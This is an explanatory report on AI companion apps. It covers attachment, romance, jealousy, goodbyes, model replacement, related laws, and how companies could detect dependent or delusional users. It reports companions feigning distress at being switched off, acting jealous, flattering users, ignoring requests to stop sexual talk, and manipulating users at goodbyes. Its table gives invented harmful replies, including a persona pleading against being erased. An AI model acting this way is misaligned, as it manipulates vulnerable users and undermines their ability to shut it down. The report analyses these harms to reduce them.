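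A companion's claims to suffer may be more dangerous than its claims to love, because they seem to give the user a duty. The best evidence is a randomised experiment, described by Knox and colleagues, in which a small humanoid robot fearfully objected to being switched off. People who heard the objection left the robot on more often than people who did not, and many said they felt compassion for it. The participants had no long relationship with the robot, so the experiment can't show how someone would react after a year with a companion. But Knox and colleagues also quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program and still worried about how she would cope if the conversations ever stopped.

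Knox and colleagues see a wider risk that people who feel empathy for a companion might refuse to switch it off even if they believed it was dangerous. They call this the empathic shutdown problem.

Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could reassure users by saying "I don't experience distress when offline". That is true, but claiming that it never feels anything would go beyond what anyone knows. Stricter honesty would take away something some users like, such as the invented family troubles that comforted the autistic man because they were like his own. Knox and colleagues would allow exceptions for products such as AI pets, whose benefit depends on the user caring for them, and for designers who believe that their system deserves protection.

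The evidence on warmth is stronger because Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the AI was. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, and colder versions were just as helpful, though users would lose a small lift in mood. But reducing warmth may be less useful than separating it from agreement. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily, it replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She trusted it more afterwards and asked for its judgement more often. The companion could have sympathised without praising the habit.

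Knox and colleagues also worry about a persona that stays friendly whatever the user does, even if it corrects the user's factual errors. They suggest short timeouts after abusive messages. One user in Chen and Hiniker's interviews was led to a paywall when her companion blocked her, so a timeout would have to end by itself and cost nothing.

### Escalation, jealousy and sex

Chen and Hiniker recommend that a companion match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it. They base this on social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by adjusting to how much the other person reveals. Their evidence is a few interviews in which the companion raised the intimacy first, including the essay that ended with thanks to "my human partner". A rule against this would disappoint users who enjoy being courted, but they could choose to allow it in the settings.

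If the user becomes a little more intimate each week and the persona always matches her, the relationship can escalate without the persona ever moving first, so a designer who wants a limit has to set one directly. The DeepSeek companion turned down an 18-year-old for several days instead of matching her, but then gave in.

A chatbot can act jealous without a romantic persona or a long relationship. Knox and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose in 2023 that he was unhappy in his marriage because he was really in love with the chatbot. Users of dedicated apps report similar behaviour, and one wrote that their Replika had said several times that it preferred to be the only one the user dated. This evidence consists of anecdotes and interviews, and no trial has tested whether a jealous persona makes people see less of their friends. Some users want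 jealousy, and Character.AI has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend". A ban on jealous personas would spoil plenty of fiction, but users would lose very little if it applied only outside stories.

A companion can also sound kind while encouraging exclusivity. When a participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand. Knox and colleagues offer "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back" as a healthy alternative. However, its second sentence resembles the promises of constant availability that Chen and Hiniker list among the behaviours that foster co-dependency, and the reply works just as well without it.

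On sexual content, Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted opposite things. One man chose Kindroid because it could make explicit images, which Replika and Nomi could not. A woman told her companion to stop when it called her "delicious" over an imaginary dinner, and it apologised, then did it again. The interviews suggest that consent matters more than explicitness, and they give no evidence that sex in itself makes attachment harmful. A ban for adults would remove something many of them choose, and Replika's sudden ban in 2023 hurt users badly. A better safeguard is a setting that the software enforces outside the conversation, so that a user's refusal still applies ten messages later. For minors, Knox and colleagues would consider switching off both romance and sexual role-play.

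### Memory, messages and endings

Users often take memory as a sign of care. One participant felt that her companion "genuinely cared" when he brought up a small detail from days before, and another's companion prepared imaginary surprises for her birthday. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference over four weeks. Removing memory would make companions worse at ordinary kindness, and probably at noticing that a user is growing steadily more desperate. Designers can instead limit how the persona uses what it remembers, so that it asks about a job interview but doesn't cite old confidences as proof that nobody else listens to the user.

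Some apps also let users edit the companion's memory or restore it to an earlier state. Knox and colleagues suggest that people might use this to erase quarrels and so never practise making up afterwards, though they acknowledge that the effect is hard to predict. Felix, who thinks the company is holding his companion captive, might see a changed memory as more evidence of interference.

Unprompted messages can reach a user when she is with other people. One companion sent jealous notifications while its user was visiting her boyfriend. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which phone notifications made people worse at a demanding task even if they didn't respond, but those notifications did not come from a companion. A complete ban on unprompted messages would also stop useful reminders, and greetings that an isolated person may look forward to. The app could instead leave out complaints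 about the user's absence and let her choose the times and subjects of its messages.

The case for restraint is unusually strong when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues showed in randomised experiments that manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people talking, and users lose almost nothing if the companion lets them go. Chen and Hiniker recommend that it accept a break-up just as gracefully. The important exception is a goodbye that may be a suicide note. A rule requiring a cheerful reply to every goodbye would be dangerous, so the system has to check for signs of crisis first.

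The last choice is what happens when the company replaces the model. Users have long grieved over such changes. Knox and colleagues mention mourning ceremonies in Japan for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after Sony stopped repairing them. They recommend that companies publish a plan at launch, which could include a way to move the companion elsewhere, insurance to keep the servers running, or a promise to release the code. Forbidding replacement would keep models with known dangers, such as GPT-4o, in use.

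The replies in this table are invented. They show how a persona might handle each choice with an adult user.

| Choice | Strongest evidence | A reply that feeds harmful attachment | A reply that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring love | Interviews | "No human could ever love you as I do." | "In our story he loves you. Outside it, I'm an AI, and I can't promise you that." |
| Claiming feelings | Randomised experiment with a robot | "It's so dark here when you leave." | "Nothing happens on my side between your messages, so you aren't leaving me alone." |
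| Warmth | Randomised trials | "You're right, and he never deserved you." | "That sounds like a painful evening. How might he describe it?" |
| Escalation | Interviews | "The essay's done. Will you be mine?" | "The essay's done. Shall I check the references?" |
| Jealousy | Interviews and press reports | "Why do you need him when you have me?" | "I hope the two of you have a good weekend." |
| Sexual content | Interviews | "You say stop, but I can't help myself." | "All right, I'll leave that out. What are we cooking?" |
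| Memory | Randomised trial, with little effect | "I remember everything. Your friends don't even ask." | "Your interview was today. How did it go?" |
| Unprompted messages | Interviews | "Six hours without a word. Where are you?" | "It's eight o'clock, when you asked me to remind you about your tablets." |
| Goodbyes | Randomised experiments | "Wait, there's something I never told you." | "Good night. Sleep well." |
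| Replacement | Users' accounts of past changes | "They're erasing me on Friday. Don't let them." | "This version closes on 1 June. You can save our chats, and the next one may sound different." |

### Rival remedies

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* proposes that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent their own sentience. The researchers judged from reading the chat logs that belief in a sentient, loving chatbot often came before other delusions. They respond to the objection that such messages are harmless in fiction by saying that one participant's delusion began with fiction.

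One such person in a group of 19 selected for signs of delusion can't show that fiction is risky for most people. A ban on platonic interest would also be so broad that it could cover a friendly remark about working together. Many people already have AI partners on general assistants, and if these were banned, some would move to apps or open models with weaker safeguards. The proposal is much stronger for romance that the user never requested, because someone who asks for help with an essay, for example, has not agreed to it.

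The main alternative is to allow adults romance within limits, so that the companion doesn't use guilt, jealousy or obstruction when they leave. This keeps most of what Owen and Marta value and removes the behaviour that is hardest to defend. But no trial has tested whether romance with these limits is safer than romance without them. The approach also depends on reliable age checks, and on limits that still hold when a user writes a possessive character for the companion to play. It would do little for Felix, whose belief could persist even if the companion kept to every limit.

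Legislators have preferred periodic reminders that the companion is an AI. These may help a newcomer who has misunderstood the product, but they are unlikely to help people who already know it is an AI. A man whose ChatGPT partner said she wished she could cook for him told Chen and Hiniker that he and the partner both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". Reminders also seem weak against delusions. Felix explains the reminders away, and Jonathan Gavalas received them too, according to Google.

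Reminding users that they "are not talking to a human" could also hurt them. A lonely user who has just disclosed something painful might read the reminder as a rejection, or as proof that nobody cares. No trial of AI companions appears to have measured this risk. The timing is easy to improve, since a notice at the start of a session carries less of this risk than one that interrupts a painful disclosure.

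Gradual endings address the distress that a sudden cut-off can cause. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could become more independent over time or bring its story to a close. They point to Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset the children who kept them, while some that were well cared for found a partner and moved away. This comparison is not evidence about adults in love. If a companion left to pursue other relationships, its user might feel they had been left for someone better.

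Some of these proposals also conflict with honesty. Knox and colleagues imagine a companion that desires a dignified termination once the user no longer needs it. The companion would then be making one more claim about having an inner life, and a user who loved it might try to talk it out of dying. Changing the companion's role seems gentler. The man in Vasiliu's review who turned his virtual lovers into sisters improved, but this is a single case. When a company must withdraw a model, it could announce a date, let users save their chats and explain what will change, without having the persona act out its own death. The company would still need to act at once if the old model was encouraging someone to harm themselves or others.

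### What the companies publish

Company rules differ mainly in how they treat adults. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Since October 2025, it has included guidance to support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. That December, OpenAI added a rule against immersive romantic role-play with teenagers. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the user's other sources of support. Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic's usage policy forbids erotic chat.

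Companion apps restrict romantic role-play mostly by age. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats, but it left romantic chats available to adults. Replika sells romance as a type of relationship. In 2025, xAI added a flirtatious companion with sexually explicit role-play to its Grok app. According to Knox and colleagues, Apple's version of the app was reportedly rated for users as young as 12 at the time.

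A company's models may not follow its published rules. In *DelusionEval*, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic still expressed romantic interest in some of the replayed conversations.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant with memory could well fall under the definition, because people use it for much more than work.

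The law does rather little for adults. An operator has to tell them that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and advises companies to consider giving the notice anyway. Owen, who knows that Iris is artificial, might never see one. Operators must also maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. From July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report signs of dependence.

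If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI. By default, it must also repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never get the first reminder. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but the law does not mention declarations of love.

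California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lawmakers also aimed it at romantic role-play and emotional manipulation of minors, and OpenAI supported it.

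Adam's Law could also change companions for adults. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A small company that doesn't want to check ages might therefore restrict romance for all its users.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires more reminders for adults than SB 243 does. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, but need not do so more than once a day. In a long session, they must repeat the reminder every three hours. They also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law does not otherwise restrict how the company designs the persona's behaviour.

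In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed measures on human-like AI that went much further than California's SB 243 and New York's law. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and intervention when a user showed signs of dependence. It banned emotional manipulation, required companions to let users leave easily, and asked providers to give notice before taking features offline. The two US laws don't cover how companions handle goodbyes or how providers replace them. The final wording of the Chinese measures may differ from the draft. To detect dependence, a provider would have to monitor very intimate conversations.

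The European Union has no law specifically on companions. Its AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that threatened suicide to keep its user might violate that ban, but an ordinary guilt appeal would be harder to fit under it. Knox and colleagues doubt that companions could count as high-risk "emotion recognition" systems, because that category seems meant for systems that classify people by their faces or other biometric data. If a companion counts only as a general-purpose model, fewer duties apply.

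American users can also sue under general law, but Knox and colleagues explain that courts offer little for purely emotional harm. A claimant would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe distress and behaved intolerably. SB 243 makes suing somewhat easier, but only if the company broke one of the law's specific rules. People injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 for each one.

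For adults, neither SB 243 nor New York's law restricts how warm a persona is, whether it declares love first, how it uses its memory, or whether it sends jealous messages. Neither requires a company to warn users before it replaces the model. Under both laws, a companion could tell an adult every three hours that it is not human and, between those reminders, beg them not to leave.

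## How risk could be measured in a product in use

China's draft measures would require a provider to step in when a user shows signs of dependence. The provider would have to recognise those signs from messages and records of use alone. It would also have to distinguish the companion's behaviour from the user's state and from any harm that follows.

### Behaviour, state and harm

The companion's behaviour is the easiest to measure, because the company holds every reply and can score live conversations much as researchers score model tests. Anthropic scored conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. It then built training data from the situations in which Claude was most often sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

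A product's replies can improve without its users becoming healthier. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards on emotional reliance. Users may have been just as attached after the update. A company has to infer their state from what they write and do in the product, and much of the harm happens outside it. For example, Dana, the invented student who keeps reinstalling her companion, could fail her course without mentioning it to the companion.

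In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and separately whether it seemed to have done so. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message Claude drafted, appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

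Users' ratings are a poor measure of risk. Anthropic reports that in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved. Felix, who thinks a company is holding his companion captive, might well give the highest rating to a companion that agreed with him.

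### Why single messages mislead

A single message reveals little about the person who typed it. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that most safety tests are also too narrow, because they score one reply or the end of a short scripted exchange, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They compare this to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are visibly jaundiced. In research they cite, talk of a relationship and similar behaviour usually first appeared after the second turn and then built up. A grade for the last reply can't show when that behaviour began or whether the model resisted at first.

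Researchers could record what happens at each turn of a conversation, including how certain the user sounds and whether the chatbot challenges or confirms a doubtful belief. They could then estimate how many turns usually pass before the first dangerous sign, and whether a design change delays it.

A company can make the same kind of comparison over months. Suppose Dana and Owen, the widower who loves "Iris", each spend ten hours with their companions in one week in May. Owen has spent about that much time almost every week for a year. Dana spent two hours a week in March, and her sessions now end at four in the morning. A rule based on weekly hours would treat them alike, but a comparison with each user's own past would flag Dana. It would also flag a user whose hours rose because they were at home with a broken leg.

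Even a complete transcript can miss people at risk. Morrin and colleagues note that psychiatry's highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say least. They suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then tracking their sleep and behaviour. The answers about certainty and evidence would help identify delusion, while the urge to continue and lost sleep are closer to signs of dependence. This would probably work better with volunteers in a study than with customers, who may resent the questions or have reasons to lie.

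Companies have begun to track risk across conversations, but mainly for emergencies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. In OpenAI's tests of cases where the risk became clear only across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors, and an error could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that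 develop over time.

### What companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both estimated how common strong attachment is among their users, but they counted different things.

| Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages |
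| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Severe attachment to Claude | About 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%) |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Severe reliance or dependency | About 1 in 2,500 conversations (0.04%) |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in February 2026, but gave no new rate for attachment. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Its categories also overlap, so the three shares can't be added together.

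OpenAI's description of worrying reliance refers to exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so in principle it would include Dana and exclude Owen. Anthropic's scale rates the strength of the bond. Its examples include telling Claude that it understands you better than anyone, which counts as moderate attachment, and "I don't know who I am without you", which counts as severe. The scale covers both friendly and romantic attachment, and neither company says how much of the attachment it found was romantic.

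The rates are hard to compare because they use different units. A user who starts a new conversation every night adds seven to a weekly count of conversations but one to a count of users, while someone who keeps a single thread open for a month might add one to each. Both companies run general assistants. Dedicated companion apps would presumably have higher rates, but none appears to have published a comparable one.

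The models used for counting also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign. A larger model then rated the remaining conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. But two raters choosing at random would agree that closely 62.5% of the time (10 of the 16 possible pairs), so this is weak evidence that the "severe" cases were severe. The first model also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results are unsuitable for estimating danger to others.

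### Screening a million users

Estimating how many users are in trouble is easier than identifying them. Suppose that an app has a million users and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, have harmful attachment. This rate is assumed, although it is similar to the companies' figures for attachment. Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of the people who have the problem (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

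It will flag 800 of the 1,000. It will also flag 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the problem, is therefore

800 / (800 + 49,950) = 1.6%.

The next table shows how much better checks would help. Each second check examines only the people whom the 99.5% detector flagged.

| Screening | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
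|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 95% specificity | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| One detector, 99.5% specificity | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Plus an independent check (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 640 | 250 | 72% |
| Plus a check that clears only half the false alarms | 640 | 2,498 | 20% |

The 72% depends on the second check's errors being independent of the first's. In practice, the second model or human reviewer would usually read the same conversation. If the detector misjudged Marta's romance with a crime boss because she never steps out of the story, the reviewer may misjudge it for the same reason. The last row shows the result if the second check clears only half of the false alarms instead of 95%. A check based on different evidence, such as a talk with the user about sleep and friends, would be more independent. Adding the second check also means that the system misses 360 of the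 1,000 people instead of 200.

A detector can look much more useful in a research sample than it would be in an app. *From Reliance to Overreliance* tested detectors for its 14 behaviours on sets where one message in five showed the behaviour. At that rate, the first detector in the table would have a positive predictive value of 80%. The researchers warn that their precision figures don't apply at natural rates. Their detectors worked satisfactorily for 12 behaviours but missed every example of the other two, which were compulsively returning to the companion and having no need to talk to anyone else. Those two are among the closest to dependence, although the data contained only six examples of them in total.

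Human checks of a model's flags have found many false alarms, even among people who had come to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports that its researchers rejected 12 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. The paper advises caution about any proportion based on a model's labels.

This also applies to the companies' base rates. If OpenAI's 0.15% were a plain count of flagged users, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would account for about two thirds of it. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it does not publish its error rates.

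A company could raise the share of correct flags by screening only a group at higher risk, such as people whose night-time use has risen sharply. If 2% of that group had harmful attachment, the first detector's positive predictive value would rise from 1.6% to about 25%. But the company would miss anyone whose harmful attachment had not changed their hours of use.

### A proposal for assessing flagged users

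The following untested proposal adapts structured professional judgement, the method behind the Stalking Risk Profile, for use inside a company. Software would look for changes over several weeks and for signs of immediate danger. A trained assessor would then read the surrounding conversation, check whether it was fiction, and mark each signal as present, partly present, absent or unknown. The assessor would often have to choose "unknown" because they cannot meet the user.

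As with the Stalking Risk Profile, the assessor would judge each of four risks separately and write a short formulation. The formulation would also cover risks from the product, such as a planned change of model. The assessor would then set a date for reassessment.

| Risk | Signals | Response if low | Response if moderate | Response if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Failed attempts to stop; lost sleep; missed work or classes; dropped friends | Leave the user alone | Remove anything that discourages leaving; offer limits that the user can set | Offer a talk with a trained person; agree on a gradual reduction |
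| Delusional conviction | Rising certainty; an answer to every contrary fact; hidden messages; actions based on the belief | Answer sincere questions honestly | Stop confirming the belief; explore other explanations | Take a clinician's advice on replies; encourage the user to see a doctor |
| Self-harm | A wish to die; a plan or the means; a final goodbye; imminent loss of the companion | Offer support | Give crisis contacts; have a person review the case quickly | Urge emergency help; alert a contact the user has chosen |
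| Danger to others | A named target; attempts to find or approach them; past violence; a weapon | Calm the conversation | Refuse help with finding or contacting the target; consult an expert | Tell the police; see that the target learns of the danger |

Dana would probably rate high for dependence and low for the other three. Felix would rate high for delusional conviction. His rating for danger to others would depend on whether he had named or looked for anyone at the company, and on any history of violence, which the assessor might not know about. Owen could trigger the detector every night and still rate low for all four, in which case the right response is to do nothing.

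OpenAI already handles possible violence in a similar way. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and the most serious cases go to an investigation that uses "structured criteria". Banned users can appeal. The proposal would extend this approach to dependence and delusion, where the responses can be much milder. For example, *From Reliance to Overreliance* suggests that when a user keeps deferring to a companion, it could ask for the user's own judgement before giving advice.

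Abrupt endings need particular care. Morrin and colleagues say that a chatbot that stops responding when a subject becomes difficult is like a psychotherapist who walks out of the room. Psychotherapy that ends early tends to be associated with poorer outcomes. They concede that this doesn't prove any chatbot rule harmful, but an attached user might find a sudden refusal even harder than a therapist's patient would.

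### Privacy, stigma and wrong flags

The private conversations that a company would have to monitor may also describe the user's friends and family, who have not consented to monitoring. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that a company could reuse signals of attachment for personalisation or engagement. For example, a marketing team could use a safety team's list of the most attached users to identify those least likely to cancel. A company that collects such data should therefore keep it away from marketing, delete it after a short time and tell users it exists.

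False alarms can hurt users like Owen, and users who expect them may hide their feelings, which would make the detector miss more of the people it was meant to find. People with few other sources of support have the most to lose. *From Reliance to Overreliance* argues that more intrusive responses should require more evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. A gentle question might be acceptable when most flags are wrong, but a call to the user's family would not be.

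OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one way to involve another person with the user's consent. An adult can nominate a contact in advance. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff review the case and aim to do so within an hour. If notified, the contact learns only that self-harm came up in a concerning way and receives no transcript. The feature would help the most isolated users least, because someone who has dropped all their friends may have nobody to name.

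### Warning a threatened person

Danger to others is the one risk that the user's consent cannot settle. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police named the account's 18-year-old owner as the suspect in the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Neither report suggests that the suspect was attached to the chatbot.

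O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had not found credible and imminent planning, the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a dangerous user may never discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT, and it would refer the same account today. After the shooting, the company also discovered that the suspect had used a second account, so banning one account is not enough to keep a person off the service.

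A lower threshold will produce more mistaken reports. Suppose ten of a million users will attack someone, and a detector with a specificity of 99.9% finds nine of them. It will also flag about 1,000 people who won't attack, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Human reviewers would remove many false alarms, but the Tumbler Ridge case shows that they can also dismiss a real danger.

Calling the police also has risks. According to Morrin and colleagues, the user whom ChatGPT told that he "should want blood" was a 25-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He died in April 2025 in what they call "suicide by cop". If a company reports someone like Felix, it should tell the police that he may be psychotic and what he believes, so they can bring a mental health worker.

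In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. This duty doesn't clearly apply to a chatbot company, because the company isn't treating its users. Van Dort calls for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats.

Reporting a threat to the police does not guarantee that the target hears about it. Jane Doe, who sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's stalking, already knew that he was harassing her, but other people whose names allegedly appeared in his logs may not have known they were at risk. A warning could go through the police, who can confirm the target's identity and offer protection. It need not reveal anything beyond the threat. When the target works for the company, as Felix's might, the company has a conflict of interest. An outside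 expert should then review the case, since an angry customer is not necessarily dangerous.

### The study that would test it

The proposal would need a follow-up study before any company relied on it. Morrin and colleagues recommend asking people for consent to link their transcripts to health records, which would show hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Clinicians who didn't know the assessors' ratings could also interview the participants at the start, after six months and after a year. The ratings would have to predict harm better than a simple rule based on hours of use and earlier loneliness or depression.

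To estimate how many cases the detector missed, the study would have to include people it had not flagged. Choosing them at random would be expensive. With the 99.5% detector from the table, 200 people with harmful attachment remain among about 994,000 unflagged users, so interviews with 5,000 of those users would be expected to find one. Researchers would do better to include extra people from groups at higher risk and then weight the results to match the whole user base.

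Testing whether the responses work would require a randomised trial. People tend to come to a company's attention at their worst and often improve regardless of what anyone does, so a before-and-after comparison would make almost any response look effective. Researchers could randomly assign users with moderate dependence to the proposed response or the ordinary product, but they could not ethically withhold help from someone at high risk of suicide. If that help prevented harm, the original high risk ratings would look wrong, a problem that already affects studies of the Stalking Risk Profile.

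*Characterizing Delusional Spirals* asks companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody was harmed. These reports would help researchers choose the signals, but they would not replace the follow-up study, because they don't show how often the same signals occur in users who stay well. Consent would still be difficult to get. Felix is unlikely to join a study run by the company he thinks is holding his companion captive, so independent researchers would have to recruit people like him, probably through psychiatric services.
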